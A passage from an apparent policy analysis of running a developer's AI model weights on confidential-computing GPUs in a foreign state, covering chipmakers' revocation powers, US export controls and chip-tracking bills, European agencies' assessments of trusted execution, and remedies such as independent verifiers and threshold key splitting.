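| Switch off a chip remotely | Suspected, and NVIDIA denies it | Would stop at once | Would fail |
| Certify a false chip or report | Possible by design; outsiders have forged CPU reports | No effect | Key could go to a false machine |
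| Sign altered firmware | Possible by design, no public case | Takes effect when the machine loads it | Could pass the check |
| Read weights or prompts through a back door | Suspected | Possible only if the back door is already there | Would not show in the report |

### Stopping the model without touching it

The number of GPUs a revocation affects depends on which certificate in the chain NVIDIA revokes. Revoking one GPU's identity certificate affects only that GPU. Revoking the provisioner's certificate affects every GPU that provisioner has certified, and revoking the B200 model's certificate affects all B200s. NVIDIA could single out state B's server, because NVIDIA's services record the GPU's unique identifier with each query.

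Once the GPU has opened its encrypted session with the VM, it can compute without contacting NVIDIA again, at least in the design that Gu and colleagues reconstructed. The revocation takes effect only when the VM next needs the key, so State B would have as much time left as if the developer itself had refused to release it.

The refusal comes from the developer's key service. A revoked certificate blocks state B only because the developer's policy tells the verifier to respect revocations. The developer could write a policy that ignores them or accepts expired reference values. That would remove its warning that a GPU's signing key had been stolen, so it would do this only if it strongly wanted state B to keep access to the model. A maker's power to stop key releases therefore depends largely on the developer's cooperation.

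A maker may also stop key releases by failing to renew certificates. The certificates behind NVIDIA's reference values expire, and NVIDIA has less commercial reason to renew them for a ten-year-old GPU with few users than for current products. State B's ministries could lose access to the model because NVIDIA had ended a product line, even if no one meant to cut them off.

According to Unmitigated Risk's *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* (2026), Intel removed SGX, a product of this kind, from its consumer processors in 2021, about six years after introducing it. Its main uses on PCs, copy protection and Ultra HD Blu-ray playback, didn't bring in enough business to sustain it. Existing processors kept the feature, but anyone who replaced a PC with a newer one lost it. Intel continued to offer SGX on servers.

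Intel is also generally understood to have closed its first online attestation service for SGX in 2025, after telling customers to move to a newer scheme whose verifier they can run themselves. Before treating this as a precedent, State B should check Intel's notices, especially for how much warning customers had and what happened to processors that could produce only the older kind of report. Such a processor would still work as well as before, but it could no longer pass attestation with a key service that required the closed Intel service.

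### Firmware and spare parts

State B can keep copies of the firmware it already has, so the server will still run if the maker stops issuing updates. But once somebody publishes a flaw in that firmware, the developer will want to reject the old version, and only the maker can sign a new one.

Withholding spare parts works even more slowly. State B's weights fit on four B200s, which have about 730 GB of usable memory in total. Suppose, for illustration, that each GPU has a 5% chance of failing each year. Each then has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of lasting five years, and the chance that at least four of the server's eight GPUs still work is about 98%. This estimate leaves out failures of parts that all eight share, such as the board they sit on, and assumes that the developer approves an image that runs on four GPUs. Even so, a state that bought a second server for parts could probably keep the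 model running through an embargo for as long as the model was worth using.

### Forging a machine and reading its contents

Scopelliti and colleagues note that the certificate chain ends in the maker's own root, so the maker can certify any key as belonging to a genuine chip. The developer's list of approved GPUs wouldn't catch a false certificate, because the maker could put an approved identifier on it.

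Intel could forge a CPU report as Chuang and colleagues did. It wouldn't have to extract a certifying key first if CENSUS is right that Intel can derive those keys. NVIDIA would need another method, because verification depends on the CPU's report. It could put a GPU with altered firmware into a genuine server that runs the approved image, and the image would load the weights into that GPU. Either company would also have to reach the key service, which is easier if the service is on the internet than if state B runs it offline on its own premises.

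Firmware that NVIDIA had altered would still pass the GPU check, because NVIDIA publishes the values that the verifier compares it with. State B could compare its firmware's hash with the hash that other countries received, which would expose a version made only for state B but not one sent to everyone. AMD could alter the microcode (small updates to a processor's internal instructions) in its CPUs. Google found a weak hash in the way AMD processors check microcode signatures, according to Unmitigated Risk's timeline. An attacker could use this flaw to load malicious microcode beneath SEV-SNP. AMD could do so without the flaw, since it holds the signing key.

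A maker could also have built a back door into the hardware from the start. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) says that attestation can't detect a back door in the components it measures, because firmware that shipped with a back door still matches its approved hash. Access to the source code would help outsiders check the firmware. The paper describes Intel's TDX module as open source and reproducible from source, although CENSUS could not reproduce the copy on Google's machines. It says that AMD's SEV firmware lacks even basic documentation. The paper finds no scalable way to confirm that a chip matches its published design, though inspecting random samples helps somewhat.

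These sources describe no case of a maker forging a report or reading a customer's data. The suspicion is based on what the makers could do, and state B has no test that would remove it.

State B controls the server's network, so it can limit what a back door sends out. The developer can't rely on that limit, because State B might cooperate with the chipmaker. A Canadian or French developer would have to trust that American chipmakers, and a government that can give them orders, won't take its weights.

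### Export controls

Governments can restrict who buys or uses the chips, which is simpler than secret signing. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the US Commerce Department has broad authority to block or allow exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress.

The department's policy changed several times in 2026. On 13 January its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of NVIDIA's H200 to China and began reviewing them case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By November, NVIDIA had told investors that it had stopped selling licensed H200s there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A Chinese buyer that had planned around the January rule would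 have had less than a year to place its orders.

Export rules have mostly governed shipments. Limits on shipments would restrict state B's spares and expansion but wouldn't affect the server it has already installed. On 16 November BIS extended the rules to remote use, with an interim rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips, including chips in countries that the export controls don't target. Chinese companies had been able to remotely use chips that they weren't allowed to buy (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The affected customers could lose access while the chips keep working for others.

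The rule targets Chinese companies, but related measures also cover other countries. The Standard reported that the Commerce Department would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. The restrictions could affect a Singaporean agency that used Gemini on its own premises and wanted more GPUs, unless the department exempted it.

NVIDIA is helping to carry out the policy. It told customers that it wouldn't sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. On 30 November NVIDIA said that it was applying the remote-access rules worldwide and that it supported a law to give them "statutory authorization". That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House in January and was still waiting in the Senate. NVIDIA's support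 for it may mean the company considers the rules' legal basis open to challenge.

A better-known example of an order affecting ordinary users came in October 2019, when the American software company Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts in about three weeks to comply with a US executive order. It reversed the decision later that month after obtaining a licence from the US government. Those customers depended on a company's online accounts much as state B would depend on a key service. The case also shows that a government can be persuaded to make an exception, though a hospital would need one before the deadline.

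US lawmakers have also proposed restricting maintenance. The first version of the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking machines, would have barred firms such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines already installed at customers' sites. Eastland reports that a softer version would instead require them to get US permission. The bill doesn't cover GPUs, but if the same approach were applied to GPU repairs, state B's access to spare parts would depend on US licensing.

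### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the bill that bears most directly on the hardware in state B's server. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the voting record in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final text, along with the Match Act and a third bill on chip exports. It was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances looked good.

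Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips within a year of the law's passage. The definition, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections. The mechanism has to show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted". Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, objects that periodic inspections give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it may not cover a server that stays where it is.

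The act would reveal where chips are but provide no way to disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The article also reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

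In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed time-limited licences for chips and international cooperation on licensing GPUs. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described an early version of the idea that would keep unlicensed chips from booting.

The details would matter a great deal to state B. If the chip checked its licence only at start-up, a running server would continue until its next restart. If the chip also stopped when the licence ran out, the licence would act as a second lease. With D days left on the developer's lease and G days left on the chip's licence, the model could run without any further approval for

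min(D, G) days.

A 90-day lease from a friendly developer would then last only seven days if the licence expired in a week. The developer can choose to accept a revoked certificate, but it couldn't waive the licence check, because the chip itself would enforce it. This proposal would give a government the direct power to stop chips, through a mechanism that NVIDIA says its chips don't contain today.

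### Location checks that use the attestation system

NVIDIA already has software that can locate GPUs. An operator installs a small program, Fleet Intelligence, on its servers, and the program sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA says it checks each GPU with the same attestation tools and remote service that confidential computing uses. The checks run daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs.

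The software estimates location from how long messages take to travel between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which puts its accuracy near that of looking up an IP address. The reasoning is simple. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a GPU that replies after t milliseconds is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 kilometres

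away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres. An operator can add delay to make a GPU look farther away but can't make it look closer, provided that the reply has a signature only that GPU could have made.

The software was optional when NVIDIA announced it in December 2025. About a year later, the company said it would require it of "neocloud" providers (cloud firms that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, so that customers can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed what happens to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A ministry with its own server isn't a neocloud, but the requirement could affect state B if it rented space from one. According to a copy of NVIDIA's installation guide, the attestation checks are limited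 to machines outside confidential mode, so they may not yet work on a server like state B's.

Fleet Intelligence can't cut off access by itself. NVIDIA says the program only reads data and can't change a GPU's configuration, and it has published the source code so that operators can check. But if a daily report showed that a GPU was in the wrong country, NVIDIA could revoke that GPU's certificate through a separate system, without sending the GPU a command. The published descriptions of Fleet Intelligence don't mention revocation, and NVIDIA has not said it would use the two together.

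### NVIDIA's denial and its incentives

In August 2025 NVIDIA declared in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*, the statement followed a summons from China's internet regulator over the H20 chip. NVIDIA repeated the denial in December and added that its GPUs have no hardware for tracking.

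The denial is plausible, and nothing in the evidence above contradicts it, but it rests on the company's word because the hardware and firmware are closed. More importantly for state B, the ministries have to consider more than a kill switch. A GPU without one can still lose its certificate, its valid reference values or its supply of spares, and the model would then stop at the next key release.

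NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason not to use these powers. A politically motivated revocation would alarm its foreign customers at a time when governments are spending heavily on its chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a related argument against the Chip Security Act, that compulsory tracking could drive foreign buyers away from American technology. The makers have also been slow to revoke even when security called for it. Unmitigated Risk notes that vulnerable SGX machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in 2022, and Intel still counts processors vulnerable to TEE.fail as up to date.

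This incentive protects state B against arbitrary decisions by NVIDIA, but less against the US government. In 2025 NVIDIA lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep an export measure out of the defence bill. In March 2026 its trade association called the requirements of the Chip Security Act untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed it. The political climate then changed after reports linked NVIDIA's chief executive to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling. By the end of November NVIDIA was requiring location software abroad and expressing confidence in Congress to set limits on exports. It had opposed similar controls for years and changed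 course within weeks, before any of the new bills had become law.

### One government or two

Gemini on Blackwell GPUs and Intel processors is the simplest case, because the same government has authority over the weights owner and all the makers. That government could cut off state B by ordering the developer to withhold the key, which is quicker and more precise than anything the makers could do. In July 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed a law that would make such orders routine for the largest models. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. State B would want to know early on how far such a law would reach copies running in other countries.

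The makers' powers add little in this case unless the developer has given up its own power to cut off access, for example by issuing a permanent key that the VM stores locally. Revoking a certificate would not affect such a machine, so the government could use only export controls and possibly a back door.

If the developer is in another country, two governments can each cut state B off. The planned service from Canada's Cohere is a case in point. Suppose each government independently has a 2% chance per year of ordering a cut-off. Over ten years, the chance of at least one order is

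1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% with one government, and 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33% with two.

The percentages are invented, and close allies may act together, which would lower the second towards the first. A foreign developer also has more freedom to help. If the United States told NVIDIA to revoke state B's certificates, Cohere could still let its key service accept those eight GPUs, if Canadian law and its contracts with NVIDIA allowed it. The US government would probably order an American developer not to accept them.

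An American developer has little reason to worry that Intel or NVIDIA will forge a machine for Washington, because Washington could approach the developer directly. A Canadian developer such as Cohere has to consider that a foreign government might obtain its weights through the makers, or end its sales to state B by restricting the chips the weights run on. Cohere and state B would then both want the arrangement to keep working without the makers' continued approval. An American developer may not be free to pursue that, because it is subject to orders from the same government as NVIDIA.

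## What government agencies have concluded about relying on it

Agencies in several governments have studied confidential computing, usually to decide whether a ministry or a hospital can safely put its own data on a cloud company's servers. Here the developer is in the customer's position and state B is in the cloud company's, so the agencies' warnings about hostile providers apply to state B.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published the most detailed assessment, a position paper, on 17 October 2025. The paper covers the TEEs in Intel, AMD and Arm processors but doesn't evaluate NVIDIA's confidential mode. It is still relevant to a server with eight B200s, because the confidential VM holds both the file key K and the GPUs' session keys.

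### The French agency's four attackers

ANSSI sorts attackers by the access they have. The last column applies its categories to the weights on state B's server.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | ANSSI's judgement | In state B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Look for leaks between virtual machines | Ordinary VMs should isolate customers adequately, and confidential VMs add a useful extra layer | Nobody, if the server runs a single VM |
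| Malicious administrator | Start, stop and alter VMs, and try to read their memory | Confidential computing is the only hardware protection on sale, but it can't stop targeted, active attacks | State B's data-centre staff |
| Physical attacker | Tap memory and connections, or extract secrets from the processor | Outside what the makers promise | State B's engineers |
| The manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain | Copy the private keys in the hardware, or force a supplier to cooperate | Outside what the makers promise | The makers, and a government that can give them orders |

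ANSSI describes protection against administrators as the core purpose of confidential computing, but concludes that the technology isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator. An administrator who copies a VM's memory gets ciphertext, but one who sets out to attack a particular VM has many other methods.

Most of those methods exploit an operating system's trust in the hardware beneath it. The hypervisor imitates some of that hardware for a confidential VM. A hostile host can feed the VM malformed data from a fake device, or send it an interrupt (a signal that makes a processor stop and handle an event) at a point where the programmers never expected one. ANSSI cites researchers who used such interrupts to change what a confidential VM does. The host can also run the VM one instruction at a time and infer secrets from the patterns it sees. Leaks of this kind usually yield little data,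 so in state B an attacker would naturally target the 32-byte key rather than the 400 GB of weights.

Researchers have regularly broken these protections in the ten years since they appeared, and ANSSI concludes that users can't fully trust them. TEE.fail became public later in the month that ANSSI published its paper, so the conclusion is based on older attacks.

It also found no independent certification to rely on. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories test security products against a published profile. ANSSI has certified some TEEs under it, but none that can run code for a remote user and prove what code is running, because nobody had written a profile for that. The developer and state B would therefore have to judge Intel's or AMD's protection from the maker's documents and any published research.

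### Which French findings carry over to weights

One of ANSSI's objections, shared by Eisoldt and colleagues, is that cloud companies supply part of the software in a confidential VM. ANSSI notes that customers can already avoid this by using bare-metal servers, which are whole machines without the cloud company's software underneath, but only if they have expert engineers. State B's own server is bare-metal, so the objection mostly doesn't apply there.

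Physical attacks matter more for shared weights than for a cloud customer's data. ANSSI tells customers who fear targeted attacks by their provider to switch to one they trust or to use their own hardware in a guarded building. State B has already done this for its prompts by buying the server, but the developer can't do the same for the weights because the plan is to put them in someone else's building.

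ANSSI's exclusion of the makers matters to both sides. The excluded category covers attackers powerful enough to coerce suppliers, which would include the government of the makers' country. Here the paper considers only data theft and tampering, not availability, so it does not address whether a maker or a foreign government could cut off state B's model.

### What section 19.6 demands

ANSSI also concluded that confidential computing alone doesn't meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French state's qualification for cloud services. The qualification affects what officials may buy. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, state bodies that put particularly sensitive data in a cloud must choose a service with specified protections, and a qualification amounts to a formal government recommendation.

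Section 19.6 deals with foreign law. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets these main conditions:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state.
- Companies based outside the EU may hold at most 24% each, and 39% together, of the provider's capital and votes. They may not have a veto or appoint most of its board.
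- If the provider uses a supplier that is based outside the EU or controlled from there, that supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes logs, certificates and the identities of users.
- Every outside supplier must leave the provider able to keep the service running, unless the supplier is itself qualified. The provider must manage this with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies.

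Comparing these conditions with the technology explains the verdict, though the position paper doesn't go through them one by one. Encryption doesn't change who owns a company. Confidential computing comes closest to meeting the condition on technical access, since it is meant to make it impossible for the operator to read the data, but ANSSI doesn't believe it would stop a determined operator.

Of these rules, the condition on keeping the service running comes closest to a guarantee for the host state. If a French provider ran the state A developer's model on B200s for French ministries, it would fail this condition however long the lease, because only the developer could release K and no other company could take over that job. NVIDIA's certificate and reference-value services might fail it too, because nobody else can sign for NVIDIA's chips. It is less clear whether the condition applies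 to NVIDIA as the designer of a chip the provider bought outright, because the text refers to companies the provider uses to deliver the service.

Two other SecNumCloud rules would affect a shared model. When a contract ends, the provider must erase the customer's data after 21 days' notice, and ANSSI accepts destroying the encryption keys as one way to do this. That gives some official backing to a developer that plans to end access by destroying K. A departing customer may also take all the data it supplied or generated by using the service, so a ministry could keep its documents and the model's answers but would have no claim to the model.

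### What France still recommends it for

ANSSI advises cloud users to enable confidential VMs wherever they can, as one of several layers of defence, and considers this a net benefit in most cases. Confidential VMs make attacks harder for other customers on the same machine, for malware with high privileges, and for a thief who tries to read the memory chips of a server shortly after it loses power. ANSSI also encourages their use on dedicated hardware, which is closer to state B's case than a shared cloud is.

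ANSSI gives stricter advice to users who expect the host to attack. They must attest everything in the trusted computing base, release secrets only after that check succeeds, and install fixes for the latest known attacks. It warns that they will have to either develop their own error-prone system or rely on a vendor's system that they can't properly inspect. They may also lose conveniences such as remote administration.

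This advice suits a developer that trusts state B's government but worries about a bribed technician, a careless contractor or a third country's hackers. Most of those people would have limited time with the machine and would also need to hide from state B. If the developer suspects the government itself, the French paper gives it no reason to send the weights.

### Switzerland's friendlier view

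*Confidential computing*, a seven-page brief from the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is much more favourable. The version of 5 May 2025 finds no technical security reason to avoid the technology and recommends it for security-critical applications wherever it is feasible and affordable. The centre expects fully homomorphic encryption to solve the problem in the long run, and treats trusted hardware as the practical answer until then. It also says confidential computing strengthens digital sovereignty, by which it means relying less on the honesty of cloud companies.

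The Swiss centre accepts that customers depend on the chipmaker instead. A cloud company could in theory collude with the chipmaker to read a customer's data, but the centre thinks this would be extremely difficult to do and even harder to hide. It considers side-channel attacks the most relevant threat, though it regards many of them as still theoretical.

The brief has held up less well than the French paper. Five months after it, TEE.fail showed that someone with a server and cheap equipment can break the protection without the maker's help. The argument about secrecy, like the makers' defence of public clouds, depends on the operator being a business that could lose customers, and state B is not a business.

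The centre reasons in the Swiss brief that a provider with no way to reach the data isn't responsible if somebody compromises it. If the parties copied that into a contract, state B could respond to a leak by citing its valid attestation reports as evidence that it couldn't have been the source. Since a host that controls the machine can forge such reports, the developer should make state B liable for the weights whatever the reports show.

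### A legal requirement for German health records

Germany requires confidential computing for one kind of data, the electronic patient record, which holds the medical documents of people with statutory health insurance. Gematik, the national agency for digital health, writes the record's specifications. Kurtze (2025), on gematik's technical blog, explains that the servers must process records in readable form, but the operator's employees must not be able to see them.

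The processing therefore happens in a trusted runtime environment. A doctor's software opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the record system. It then uses that connection to set up an extra encrypted channel to a protected instance behind the system, and this instance handles the request. This design resembles state B, where a ministry's connection would end inside the confidential VM.

gematik calls the requirement "technical operator exclusion", according to Edgeless Systems' *Case study*, which describes the company's own confidential-computing software for the record. The operator must verifiably have no access to health data, and only a TEE satisfies the requirement. The system also has to serve millions of insured people, so Germany is relying on the technology at scale. Bundesdruckerei's *Data Protection and Security in the Telematics Infrastructure*, from the German government's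 own printing and identity company, describes "Healthcare Confidential Computing" as part of the next stage of the network, combined with an architecture that checks every single action.

This is the best evidence that a government will trust a TEE to keep out the people who run a machine. However, those people work for contractors under German law, the authority that wrote the rule wants it to hold, and an operator that attacked its own servers would risk prosecution. In state B, the prosecutor and the operator could be working for the same government. The German record therefore offers a design that has been tested, but not against that kind of host.

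### Cloud rules in Germany and the EU

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has added confidential computing to its general cloud rules. Federal authorities that use outside clouds need providers that comply with the BSI's criteria catalogue, C5. Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that C5 doesn't exclude providers from outside Europe but expects them to be open about where they process data and how they handle requests from governments.

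The BSI released a new version, C5:2026, in April. It has 168 criteria and will apply to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes two criteria on confidential computing. Providers that offer it must use hardware-based TEEs, prevent their own staff from accessing customers' data and keys, and let customers check the attestation themselves. The catalogue grades attestation from weak, where the provider manages the check, to very strong, where the customer verifies everything in a fully trusted environment.

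The developer would want the top grade, but if state B's national cloud company ran the server under a catalogue like C5, the ministries would be the customers and the developer would be a supplier. According to KolTEQ's summary, suppliers may not see customers' data without the customer's authorisation, and the provider must approve suppliers' updates before installing them. State B would welcome both rules. The summary lists no protection for a supplier's secrets against the provider, so the developer would learn little about the safety of its weights from a passed audit.

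#### A test for disconnection

The BSI also published a non-binding framework for cloud autonomy on 27 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)* (2026). According to arc42's *C3A*, a summary by a software-architecture project, the service must keep running when the provider disconnects its network links to places outside the EU, and the provider must test this every year.

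State B could borrow the idea, but it would need a harder test. Suppose its lease lasts 90 days and its engineers disconnect the server from the developer and NVIDIA for a day. The server would pass because the model would keep running, but in a longer outage the model would stop at the next restart or when the lease ran out. A meaningful test would restart the server while it was disconnected and keep it disconnected for longer than the lease.

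In heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, even the BSI's representative Caspers concluded, when discussing Amazon's sovereign cloud for Europe, that it will be years before such services can run fully independently. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports a sharper objection from CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, which argues that the BSI's criteria give no protection against US laws and entrench dependence on the technology giants. CISPE's members compete with those giants, but that has no bearing on whether the criteria protect against US laws.

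C3A also calls for encryption keys to be held outside the cloud provider's control, which helps a customer protect its own documents. When a model is shared, the developer holds those keys, so the same technique weakens state B's position.

#### The European certificate and purchasing rules

The EU has worked for years on a common certificate for cloud services, the EUCS, without settling how it should treat foreign governments. In July 2024 CNIL, the French data-protection authority, complained in *Cloud* (2024) that the draft no longer let providers show that they protect data from a foreign power, as France's SecNumCloud does. C5:2026 follows the draft's middle level, "Substantial", so it brings confidential computing into an EU-aligned standard without France's ownership rules.

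The European Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which public buyers can use to compare offers, extends further down the supply chain. arc42's *EU CSF* describes sovereignty levels from 0 to 4, with the buyer setting the minimum. A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, and under guidance from June 2026 the assessment also covers suppliers and technical layers. If assessors apply this to chips, one American GPU could lower the rating of an otherwise European service. Confidential mode wouldn't raise it, because the GPU's American maker also vouches for that mode.

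In a joint statement of 17 November 2025, France's ANSSI (2025) and Germany's BSI described growing reliance on technology from outside Europe as a significant liability for security, resilience and sovereignty. Resilience covers the risk of losing a service, which the French paper on confidential computing, published a few weeks earlier, had left out.

### China's objection to the H20

China's public objection concerned control of the chips, which is closer to state B's problem than anything in the European papers. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as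 saying that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips have back doors.

The regulator published no technical evidence. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) cites the laws on network security, data security and personal information as the legal grounds for the summons, and mentions American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The summons came about two weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume. China also had commercial reasons to steer buyers towards its own chipmakers, so the episode shows what Beijing feared, or wanted its companies to fear, but doesn't establish that the H20 has a remote switch.

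Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed people, reported that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. In November 2025 Reuters, also citing unnamed sources, reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use domestic AI chips. A government that follows such a policy can't host a model on NVIDIA's confidential mode, however good the encryption is.

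Chinese firms have related technology. The Swiss centre lists Alibaba's Enclave VM among the confidential services on the market. Hygon, whose server processors descend from a design licensed from AMD, offers China Secure Virtualization, which encrypts each VM's memory much as AMD's equivalent does. In 2024, researchers at Huawei published Ascend-CC, a research design that would protect models and data on the company's Ascend AI chips even from the server's own CPU. The design is not evidence that any Ascend chip on sale offers anything comparable to the B200's eight-GPU mode with public remote attestation.

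If China offered such a mode to other countries, Chinese firms would sign the firmware instead of American ones. A host state that distrusts Washington might prefer that, but it would have the same kind of dependence. An American developer would be unlikely to accept the Chinese mode for its weights.

### What governments have bought

Statutory health insurers buy Germany's patient-record systems, and they say they use confidential computing because the law requires them to exclude the operator. The Singaporean agencies that adopted Gemini on their own premises might not use confidential mode. Buyers make purchases like these to comply with rules about where data may go and who may see it. None of these purchases shows that a government relies on confidential computing to keep a foreign model available.

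Despite the French warnings, there is a reasonable case for buying confidential computing. A ministry that has already decided to use a cloud or an outside contractor gains from turning the protection on, even if a determined attacker could get past it. ANSSI makes essentially this argument when it calls confidential VMs a net benefit.

The argument is weaker for a developer, which can serve state B's ministries over the internet from its own data centre, where the weights are safer than they would be in any foreign building. Confidential computing improves a step that the ministry was going to take anyway, but it is the developer's reason for taking the step at all. Every weakness that the agencies list is therefore a risk that the developer would otherwise avoid.

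### No agreement between states

No public agreement between governments appears to rely on GPU confidential computing to give access to a model or protect its weights. The closest examples are commercial contracts between developers and customers, and national rules on cloud services that each state enforces on its own territory.

Negotiators also couldn't write a treaty that simply requires a certified product, because none exists. The international standards bodies have started by defining terms. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 25093-1* (2026) lists a draft standard on confidential computing that was open for public comment until 3 September 2026. Its first part covers an overview and concepts, so the finished text would help two governments agree on what "attestation" means, but it wouldn't help them decide whether a particular server should pass.

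## Ways to depend less on one country's firms

No treaty or certified product guarantees state B's access, so any improvement depends on how state B, the developer and other governments arrange the checks, keys, chips and building. The three failures that matter are a cut-off of access, copying of the weights, and false attestation, in which a forged report passes the checks and the key goes to a machine that the report doesn't describe. Several remedies reduce one of these risks but increase another.

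### Checking reports without the makers' services

A verifier is an ordinary program, and anyone can check a signature without permission. State B, or a neutral body funded by several states, could run a verifier with stored copies of the makers' root certificates, the certificates of state B's own chips, the reference values for the agreed firmware, and the latest revocation lists. If NVIDIA or Intel later closed its online service, the verifier could keep checking the same chips. Intel's report-signing keys change with each security update, so state B would have to collect new certificates after every update it installed.

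Blockchain projects already check Intel's reports without relying on a service run by Intel. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Automata has deployed its version of the check on 11 public blockchains. But on a test network, the check accepted a forged report from Chuang and colleagues. A verifier run by state B would also accept such a forgery, because it would apply the same rules to the same signatures.

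Stored data also goes out of date. Expired reference values are a small problem, because the approved hash of an old firmware version doesn't change when a certificate expires. Outdated revocation lists are a bigger problem. If a thief extracts a chip's signing key and Intel revokes its certificate, a verifier that refreshes its lists every 90 days could trust the stolen key for up to 90 days after the revocation. In a complete cut-off, it would never receive the revocation. The developer bears that risk, so it would want frequent refreshes.

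If the verifier falls back on the old list whenever the connection is down, state B could cut its own cable to keep that list in use. A neutral body would handle this better, since it could fetch the lists from its own country and check whether the maker had really withdrawn the service. The developer is also more likely to accept its verdict than that of a verifier that state B's administrators can edit. Either arrangement helps only when the maker withdraws its service, and the developer can still refuse to release the key.

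### Splitting the key among several states

Five states, including A and B, could each hold a share of K, with any three shares enough to rebuild it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a curve. Take a toy key, K = 6, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The developer picks two random numbers, here 1 and 3, and computes

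f(x) = 6 + 1x + 3x² (mod 17).

The five states receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 3, f(3) = 2, f(4) = 7 and f(5) = 1. The first three can recover the key, because for any curve of this kind

K = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 9 + 2 = 23, which leaves 6.

Any other three states can do the same with different multipliers. Two states together learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key exactly one such curve passes through their two points. A real system would use a much larger modulus.

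When state B's server restarts, it sends its attestation report to all five states. Each state checks the report with its own verifier and encrypts its share of K to P, the public key the VM generated. The VM combines three shares into K in protected memory, so no state's key server ever holds K.

State B holds one key share and needs shares from two of the other four states to run the model. State A can't block it alone or with one ally, because blocking takes three refusals. If each of the four states independently had a 10% chance of refusing, at least three would refuse about 0.4% of the time, compared with 10% for a single key holder.

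The developer has a reason to dislike this, because state B also needs only two willing partners to rebuild K on an ordinary computer and decrypt the whole file. If each of the other four states had a 10% chance of agreeing to that, state B would find two about 5% of the time. The developer could insist that state B hold no share. Both calculations assume that the states decide independently, but allies often don't, so each side should count blocs of allies instead of individual states.

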